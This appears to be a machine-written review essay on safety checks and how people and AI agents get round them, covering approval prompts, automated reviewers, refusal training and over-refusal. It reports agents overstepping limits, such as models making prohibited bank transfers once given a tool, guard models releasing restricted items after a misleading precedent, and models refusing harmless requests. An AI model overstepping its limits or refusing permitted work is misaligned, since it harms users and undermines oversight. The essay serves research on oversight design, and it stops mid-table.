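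The prompts also seem to have worked where doctors had more reason to be cautious. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) analysed 36,861 cancer patients from the four trials. Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by 17% to 27%, with no sign of longer hospital stays or more transfers to intensive care.

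The INSPIRE substitute served the same purpose as the original order, because a standard antibiotic still treats the infection. The trial by Meeker and colleagues offered non-antibiotic treatments to doctors who had already decided that a patient needed an antibiotic. The INSPIRE prompt also appeared only for low-risk patients and addressed the specific drug in the order. These differences could explain INSPIRE's better results, but so could the education and personal feedback that accompanied the prompts. Neither set of trials shows how well a good substitute works by itself.

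### Why people work around safeguards

Unlike a warning, a safeguard that people can't ignore gives them a reason to look for a way around it. Hospital barcode systems are a well-studied example. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband so the software can confirm that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct.

*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* reports that Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround in this process and 31 causes. Some workarounds let a nurse produce a valid scan without checking the wristband of the patient about to receive the drug, so the software recorded a successful check. A hospital that measured safety by counting scans would have missed these skipped checks.

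Many causes of these workarounds lie in the barcode system itself and in nurses' working conditions. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, lists missing or faulty barcodes, unreliable networks, interruptions and software that doesn't fit the way nurses work. Another review, *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, also found studies that describe workarounds as a response to time pressure and operational failures.

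Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, offer a more general explanation from research on security in organisations. They propose that employees weigh the burdens and benefits of following security rules, and that each person will accept only so much burden. People comply until they reach that limit, after which compliance declines. Beautement and colleagues therefore advise organisations to use this limited willingness where it matters most.

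*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on their work, lists physical and mental effort, delays and having to restart a task among the burdens. It adds that these burdens build up across tasks, and that the burden people perceive matters more than what an observer could measure.

Herley compares the time a warning takes with the harm it prevents, judging each piece of advice separately. But if people have a limited budget for such demands, one demand can reduce compliance with another, even if both are worthwhile. Suppose a nurse will accept 20 minutes of extra work per shift for safety checks. A hundred scans at 10 seconds each take about 17 minutes, which fits the budget. If five of them fail and each failure takes another two minutes to resolve, the total rises to about 27 minutes. The nurse may then start skipping even the checks that work. Preventing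 the five failures would save more time than cutting every scan from 10 seconds to 5.

The model is easier to apply after the fact than in advance, because nobody can observe a person's budget directly, but interviews support the idea that people weigh security against their work. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, analysed 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies and identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Later researchers use the term "shadow security" for the measures that security-conscious employees devise when they believe the official ones are unworkable. These employees are still trying to be safe, but security staff may not know what protection they are using.

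### Features that provoke workarounds

The evidence most strongly links workarounds to software that blocks necessary work. This link recurs in the hospital reviews and the interviews with employees, and programmers respond similarly. Fischer and colleagues describe earlier research in which simplified encryption libraries made code more secure but led to fewer working programs. The libraries often couldn't do what a project required, so programmers went back to Stack Overflow for examples. People can therefore return to an unsafe source when the safer option doesn't do what they need.

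False alarms waste people's time and give them reason to doubt the next alarm. Gorski and colleagues cite research in which programmers gave false positives and complicated error messages as major reasons for not using bug-finding tools. Most of the evidence on false alarms, including the browser studies, shows people ignoring or abandoning a safeguard. It is less clear whether false alarms also lead people to evade a safeguard they can't ignore, though the compliance budget predicts they would.

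An official way to get exceptions should reduce the need for workarounds, but the evidence is indirect because none of the trials above compared the same block with and without one. The trials show that designers can allow exceptions and keep some of the benefit. Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic could still prescribe it, yet unnecessary prescriptions fell. INSPIRE's prompt was even easier to override. The near hard stop also allowed exceptions, but some patients missed treatment, so the process for getting an exception also has to be quick enough for the work.

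### What carries over to software agents

A denied agent is in a similar position to the nurse with the faulty scanner. Its prompt still contains the task, but the guardrail has blocked one way of completing it. With the near hard stop, clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of alerts. That figure is only a rough human counterpart to q, the probability of trying another unsafe route after a denial, because some of those orders were medically justified. But it suggests that repeated attempts after a block can come from ordinary commitment to a task, with no intention to cause harm.

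A guardrail that checks an agent's proposed tool call steps in at about the same point as Fischer and colleagues' reminder to programmers, when the actor has chosen a specific action but has not yet carried it out. Any substitute the guardrail suggests has to achieve the user's goal. The guardrail should also check the agent's revised action, because an agent could make the same kind of mistake as the programmers who combined secure examples into insecure code.

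Agents also need a permitted route for exceptions, such as asking a person to approve an action that the guardrail has blocked by mistake. The monthly reviews in the Pennsylvania trial looked specifically for patients who had gone without necessary treatment. If the trial had counted only the unsafe actions that the hospital's alert stopped, the alert would have looked like a clear success. Developers can similarly review the legitimate tasks that an agent left unfinished after a block.

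Other findings depend on human limitations that agents don't share. A person can overlook a message on the screen, whereas the software around an agent can put the message directly into its next prompt, though the agent may still act against it. An agent also doesn't get tired or bored over a six-month trial, and it doesn't remember alerts from earlier tasks unless its developers give it a memory of them.

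Because an agent doesn't tire, a developer can't count on inconvenience to limit its attempts. Typing a justification or phoning a pharmacist takes a person time and effort, which may discourage an unnecessary exception. An agent has no comparable reason to avoid writing a justification or trying again, so the developer has to set a limit on retries. Concern for reputation is also unlikely to restrain an agent, because it has no professional standing to protect. A written justification could still help a person reviewing the agent's actions, but the success of accountable justification among doctors is weak evidence that it would change what an agent does.

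The compliance budget still applies to the agent's user. Every mistaken block can take up the user's time, whether they have to approve the action, rephrase the request or finish the work themselves. Users can respond by loosening the agent's permissions or switching off the checks, so false alarms can make a guardrail ineffective even if the agent never evades it.

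## How people handle approval prompts from AI agents

Every approval prompt uses up some of a user's limited willingness to comply with safety checks. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The prompt works like an active browser warning because the action waits until the user answers.

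A browser, however, warns people only when it has found some sign of danger. An approval prompt usually appears because of the kind of action the agent has proposed, so a developer may see the same dialog before a routine test and before the deletion of a database. The user has to judge whether each action is safe. In the model of retries, r is close to 1 for the actions that trigger a prompt, because every unsafe one reaches the user. The outcome depends almost entirely on h, the chance that the user rejects an unsafe action.

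Few prompts concern anything unsafe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Most stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would each have triggered a prompt in the ordinary approval mode. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. If those 7 were the only ones worth stopping, about 1 prompt in 100 would have been needed. At these rates, a request that leads to 300 tool calls would produce about 22 prompts, and roughly four in five such requests would contain nothing to stop.

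The user also has to understand the prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company could rely on prompts in Claude Code because its typical user is a developer who can read shell commands. For Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, Anthropic instead confined the agent to a virtual machine. Even developers can struggle, because a prompt typically shows a command without its effects. For example, a command that runs a script doesn't show what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examis 290 reports of agents harming files and attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts.

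### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. To compare this model with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

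Of the 1,053 commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by each alone, or by neither.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

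Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. Those six were 5% of the commands the check missed, so the testers added little protection beyond the check.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles habituation to browser warnings. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

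The testers were being paid to complete a coding task and had little reason to protect the files, which weren't theirs. Browser experiments in similar conditions produced inflated clickthrough rates, so developers working on their own projects might well stop more than 13.6%. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The commands may also have favoured the automated check. An agent's real mistakes often arise from the user's task and can look like reasonable problem-solving, and an earlier version of the check missed a larger share of those. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. In the company's other tests, however, the check rarely blocked harmless actions.

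The company was studying its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. In an independent commentary with the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't make people safe. He points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent verification, particularly of the company's claims about prompt injection.

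An independent experiment found people much better at rejecting unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked an average of 59.6% of these seven. Most of them allowed a phone call to the airport, possibly because they considered it helpful. Excluding that call, they blocked an average of 68%.

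Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18, and 7 were overreach, whereas the paid testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts. Showing fewer prompts may not help much by itself. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model automatically approved 8 harmless actions, leaving 10 prompts, 7 of which were overreach. The 44 people in that group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who saw all 18 prompts.

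### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A careful user would approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe, so these rates don't prove that people aren't paying attention.

Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous prompts that a user rejects, and f the share of safe prompts that the user rejects. The approval rate is

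1 − ds − (1 − d)f.

Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous, as in OpenAI's snapshot. A reviewer who rejects no safe prompts would approve 99% of all prompts if they caught every dangerous one, and 99.9% if they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The observed approval rate of 97% is lower than both, which suggests that most rejections concern harmless actions that the user didn't want. The approval rate therefore doesn't show how carefully users check for danger.

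Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% of plans that people reject when Claude presents them for approval, so people don't approve everything put in front of them. But people often reject a plan in order to edit it, since the option to reject lets them tell Claude what to change. A plan also covers a whole piece of work, so it gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. A difference in attention probably explains part of the gap between 3% and 39%, but the two figures don't show how much.

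Surveys give more direct evidence of inattention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

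Practitioners try to save their attention for risky requests. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is sensible if the prompt makes the risk visible, but it works less well when a dangerous action looks like a familiar command.

Many developers who carefully review the code their agents write are less careful about approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reviewing finished code can't replace reviewing actions, because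 an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how carefully they review actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

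Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that these comparisons give people something concrete to check, though careful people may be more likely to look at them in the first place.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that a person can study a request closely and still approve something harmful. In the study, 36 people supervised agents whose work could contain defects that produced no visible failure. Participants ran tests and inspected the results but failed to obtain the evidence that would have exposed those defects. Their confidence stayed about the same even on tasks where they caught far fewer defects. Their job was broader than answering approval prompts, so this evidence is indirect.

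### How supervisors work around the prompts

Users can also avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run any program written for it, so the second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first. In addition, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

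OpenAI saw similar behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch Codex to Full Access, a mode where the surrounding software enforces no limits, and a sizable minority of users inside the company who allowed every command beginning with "python". Others approved commands they didn't fully understand. Both companies were promoting automated reviewers when they published these accounts, so they had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of manual approval. But their accounts match, and they concern settings whose use a company can count directly.

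These choices are workarounds by the supervisor, not the agent, but they let the agent carry out an unsafe action without the review that the prompt was meant to ensure. Unlike a nurse who skips a barcode scan, the supervisor is using a setting that the vendor provides and may even intend people to use. Turning off the prompts can be reasonable on a personal project in an isolated environment, but on a machine connected to an employer's systems, it removes a protection that other people may be relying on.

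A rough calculation shows why users are tempted to avoid approval prompts. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that speed, the 720 prompts in OpenAI's snapshot would take about 95 minutes. A user who caught all seven rejected actions would spend about 14 minutes per action stopped, which is worthwhile if a typical mistake sets the user back by hours. A user who caught 13.6% of them would spend about 100 minutes per action stopped. The calculation leaves out interrupted concentration and the time an agent sits idle until its user returns, both of which make prompts look worse.

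The harm from ignoring prompts is also hard to see from within a project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 290 reports, all involving harm, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. These reports show that the risk is real, but they can't show how often people use automatic approval without trouble.

People don't readily commit to more carefully written rules. Yan gave a third group of participants four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and let them choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of overreach, less than the group with no rules. The reason is unclear, and Yan recruited part of the group later, without random assignment. Still, about nine in ten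 of the overreach actions that went through did so because someone clicked "allow" at the prompt, and the rest ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Experienced users seem to move from approving individual steps to watching the work as a whole. Anthropic found that they use automatic approval about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting can correct an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it comes too late to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

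Product designers can reduce the temptation by asking for approval less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts with a sandbox that lets the agent write inside its workspace but blocks network access by default. Auto mode also ignores standing rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, so the commands they cover still go through the automated check, even if someone wrote the rules to avoid prompts.

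### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

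Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every level of severity. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers people doing their own work, who had something to lose if the agent caused harm.

This comparison is weak because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, while a user choosing a mode needs to know the share of all sessions that contain serious harm. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind and the safety systems flagged 100 manual and 300 automatic ones, about 6 manual sessions and 7 automatic sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode ranks worse whenever its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. This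 could happen if, for example, they run longer and give the safety systems more actions to examine. If both kinds of session are equally likely to be flagged, auto mode keeps its advantage.

Auto mode also wasn't yet the default, so the users who turned it on may have had more experience or given their agents different work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show that switching modes would reduce harm for a given user.

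Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves instead of relying on the automated check. It had earlier acknowledged that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. This advice fits the 13.6% figure if careful reviewers are much better than average ones. But the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers who review code carefully may not notice that they are less careful when approving an agent's actions. Manual review of sensitive actions is more likely to work if the prompts are rare and state the consequences in plain language.

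### Whether automated reviewers drift

Earlier decisions can distort an automated reviewer's later ones, even though it doesn't get tired. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, all small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model acted as a guard that decided whether to carry out another agent's requests, such as deleting a file or approving a refund. Some items were off limits, for example a file under a legal hold, which is an order to preserve it for a court case.

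The researchers gave each guard a queue of ten items, the seventh of which was restricted. The queue had two versions that differed only in the third item. In one, it was an ordinary file or refund. In the other, it was a look-alike that had once carried the same restriction, but someone with authority had since lifted that restriction, so releasing the look-alike was correct. The table shows the share of runs in which the guard did not release the restricted item, for four of the models.

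| Guard model | After an ordinary item | After a legitimate look-alike |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 99.9% | 94.7% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% |

All 13 models did worse after the look-alike, though for two of them, including Seed-OSS-36B, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. One look-alike was enough to produce the effect and three more added little, which makes it quite different from human habituation.

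To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the guard's record of its own decisions. When they changed the earlier release to a skip, the guard became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's current status beside it removed at least 87% of the problem in every model they tested. The guards were apparently copying their earlier decision without checking whether it applied. Most of the models the researchers asked for a verdict before acting said the restricted item was allowed.

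Larger reviewers may have a related weakness. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its own check had let through and found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. The check's steady performance in the tester study doesn't rule out this weakness, because a clearly dangerous command reveals it only if a similar but legitimate command came first.

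The experiments by Tian and colleagues mostly used artificial queues and models with reasoning turned off, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in deployed systems. The effect also appeared in four models with reasoning turned on, in a simulated telephone-support task. Judging each release without the session's history helped most of the affected models, but it required an extra model call and made the guards ask the user more often. Additional training on paired examples brought nearly every model that received it close to 100% without those drawbacks.

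When software learns permissions from a user's past approvals, human and automated drift could reinforce each other. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so designers shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. An automated reviewer that learned from the testers' last 50 clicks would be learning from a period when they approved about 95% of dangerous commands.

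## Refusal, over-refusal and safe completion in language models

Approval prompts and automated reviewers intervene only after the model has proposed an action. Developers also try to prevent unsafe proposals by training models to refuse certain requests. They developed most of this training for chatbots, which only output text, and it carries over imperfectly to agents that take actions.

### How models learn to refuse

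Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which decline harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Traditionally, the grader rewards the model for refusing requests that developers class as harmful and for complying with the rest.

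Refusal training works well when a request reveals its purpose, but badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They twice asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the technical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when they asked more bluntly how to light the charge.

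The wording determined the outcome, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases. When the model can't tell a fireworks technician from a bomb-maker who asks politely, neither complying nor refusing is a good answer. A stricter boundary would have turned away the technician, and a looser one would have helped the bomb-maker.

### Over-refusal and how to measure it

Over-refusal occurs when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one, as when a system administrator asks a chatbot how to kill a frozen process and gets a lecture about violence. Researchers measure it by collecting such requests and calculating the share that a model declines. XSTest and OR-Bench, both published in 2024, established this method for chatbots.

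Newer chat models seldom fail such tests. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published results, gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the questions Opus 4.5 refused were related to chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking, so people who work on those subjects would have harmless requests refused much more often than average.

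Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos is the version for vetted users. The public uses Fable, which is the same model with additional classifiers that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers still block some harmless requests.

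Such classifiers can block far more than the model itself refuses. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the earlier Claude Fable 5 through a set of economically useful tasks, the safeguards passed about 8% of them, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology. An over-refusal rate for the model alone can therefore be a poor guide to what users of the whole product experience.

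### Safe completion

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe completion, which judges the answer instead of the request. The model should help as much as it can without breaking the safety policy.

The company first revised its policy. Under its earlier rules on illicit behaviour, the model refused any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and any request that looked too similar. Under the new rules, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm. Someone who asks how car thieves operate can get a broad overview of well-known methods but no working instructions. The model still refuses if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if it could otherwise have given general information.

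For supervised fine-tuning, a model reads each request alongside the relevant policy, reasons about it and chooses one of three responses:

- **Direct answer:** it answers in full if the request is harmless.
- **Safe completion:** it gives general guidance without operational detail if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it.
- **Refusal with redirection:** it declines, briefly explains why and offers constructive alternatives if it can't safely help even in part.

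Another model filters out unsafe examples. The model in training then gets the remaining examples without the policy text, so it has to learn to apply the policy from memory.

In reinforcement learning, graders give each answer two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it commits a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score, h, can be high for either of two reasons. An answer helps directly if it does what the user asked, and indirectly if it explains a refusal well and offers relevant alternatives. The reward for answer i is

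rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ.

The following scores are invented, but they show how this rule ranks possible answers to the question about pyrotechnics.

| Answer | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| All the specifications | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A one-sentence refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with safe ways to proceed | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| General guidance with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

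GPT-5's actual answer resembled the third row. It declined to give the specifications, pointed to fireworks safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A licensed technician could finish the job with this help, and it would teach an unlicensed person little that was dangerous.

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but because the rule multiplies the scores, an answer with a minor violation can get a higher combined score than a fully safe one if the violation makes it helpful enough. How often this happens during training depends on how harshly the grader scores borderline content.

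### How often answers are unsafe, and how severe they are

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which shows how the products differed but not why, because the two models differ in much besides safety training.

Both pairs of models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

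In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The graders scored only safe answers for helpfulness, so the gain doesn't mean that the model helped people do harm. They gave 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety information and 3 to a concrete alternative or partial answer, so replacing a bare refusal with an explanation raised the score. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training rewarded much the same behaviour as the scale does.

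To measure severity, the researchers had a model grade each unsafe answer on how much harm it could do and how likely that harm was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages don't show how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

Human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. Their ratings provided a way to look at frequency and severity together.

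| Model | Answers rated unsafe or borderline unsafe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Controlled, refusal training | 13% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completion | 10% | 53% |
| o3 | 15% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 10% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by 33%, while the combined share of unsafe and borderline answers fell by about 23%. Between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the declines were 50% and about 33%. In both comparisons, the unsafe and borderline answers that remained were therefore less severe on average. The controlled pair is better evidence for the training method, although Yuan and colleagues treat its two models as equal in overall safety because the difference is so small.

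### Keeping the refusal and adding an alternative

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different design, in which the model still refuses a harmful request but then explains why and suggests something safe. The method needs no retraining. It uses activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it generates each token (a word or part of a word).

The researchers find two directions in these internal activations. The refusal direction is the average difference in activations between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. To find the alternative direction, they have the model respond to the same harmful requests with bare refusals and with refusals that include a reason and a safe alternative. They take the average difference in activations between these two styles and remove the part that overlaps with the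 refusal direction.

When a request arrives, the method measures how closely the model's activations align with the refusal direction, averaged over all the layers, and steers only if the result is positive. It then varies the strength of each direction over the course of the answer. For token i of a maximum of T, the strengths are

λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) · (1 − √(i/T)) and λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) · (1 + √(i/T)).

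For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength starts at 1.5, the alternative strength at 1.0, and T is 512. The alternative strength overtakes the refusal strength after about 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, so the answer should open with a refusal and then move on to something more useful.

The table shows results for four sets of harmful requests. The last column is calculated from the others and gives unsafe alternatives as a share of all responses.

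| Model and steering | Offers an alternative | Offers a safe alternative | Offers an unsafe alternative |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 24.5% | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal only | 24.4% | 23.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, alternative only | 66.6% | 50.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both (ALTSTEER) | 74.6% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 89.8% | 84.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both (ALTSTEER) | 90.3% | 83.1% | 7.2% |

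On Llama, ALTSTEER nearly tripled the share of responses with a safe alternative, but it also made unsafe alternatives about six times as common. Kwon and colleagues report a rise in leakage from 8.6% to 18.0%, which understates the increase because leakage is the share of offered alternatives that are unsafe, and the steered model offers many more alternatives. Qwen already offered alternatives most of the time, and steering it brought no benefit.

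Llama refused almost as often with ALTSTEER as without it, so the extra unsafe content did not come from abandoning refusals. A response can open with a refusal and still give harmful information later. OpenAI's safe-completion training should in principle prevent this better because its reward depends on the safety of the whole answer, whereas ALTSTEER never checks what the alternative says. The researchers compared ALTSTEER with other steering methods but not with safe-completion training, so how the two compare in practice is unknown.

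ALTSTEER had little effect on compliance with harmless requests. Llama's compliance on XSTest stayed at 93.6%, and Qwen's fell slightly, from 96.8% to 95.2%. SafeSwitch, a competing method, produced safe alternatives more often on Qwen (90.5%) but cut Qwen's compliance on XSTest to 74.4%.

### How users react to refusals

People much prefer partial help to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 request-response pairs. Partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable detail, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive for asking had almost no effect on these perceptions.

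In the same study, nine language models rarely chose partial compliance on their own, and six reward models, which developers use as graders in reinforcement learning, undervalued it. Developers who want partial compliance may therefore have to reward it explicitly, as OpenAI did with indirect helpfulness.

Zheng and colleagues measured users' perceptions, which are not evidence of safety because people might also like an answer that revealed something dangerous. A better-received refusal could still improve safety if it makes users less inclined to rephrase the request or switch to a model with weaker safeguards, much as a usable exception process should reduce workarounds, but the study did not test this.

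### When refusals in chat don't carry over to actions

Safe completion, as OpenAI describes it, scores the model's final response, but an agent can delete a database and then write a harmless message about it. Several studies from 2026 tested whether models that refuse a request in words also refrain from carrying it out.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests and rules, both with and without a working transfer tool. Nobody in the scenarios was attacking the system. Some requests described the transfer ambiguously, needed arithmetic, claimed special authority or mentioned an emergency.

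Without the tool, Llama never recommended breaking the rules. With it, Llama attempted or completed a prohibited transfer in 63% of the plain requests and 85% of the ambiguous ones. Mistral followed the rules on all the plain requests but broke them in 76% of the ambiguous ones. The abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but the detailed results show that Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of some kinds of request.

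Yu and colleagues also report that when requests needed arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases but completed them in only 41%. They conclude that external guardrails can hide a model's unsafe tendencies. This comparison doesn't support that conclusion, though it may be true. The 82% comes from a version of the bank that blocked violations and the 41% from one that let them through, so blocking can't explain the difference.

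The experiment is also limited because a chatbot loses nothing by declining a transfer it couldn't make anyway. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the steps between chatting and acting. They gave eight open-weight models malicious requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and changed only the instructions and tools around each request. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

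| Model | Ordinary chat | Told it is an agent | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
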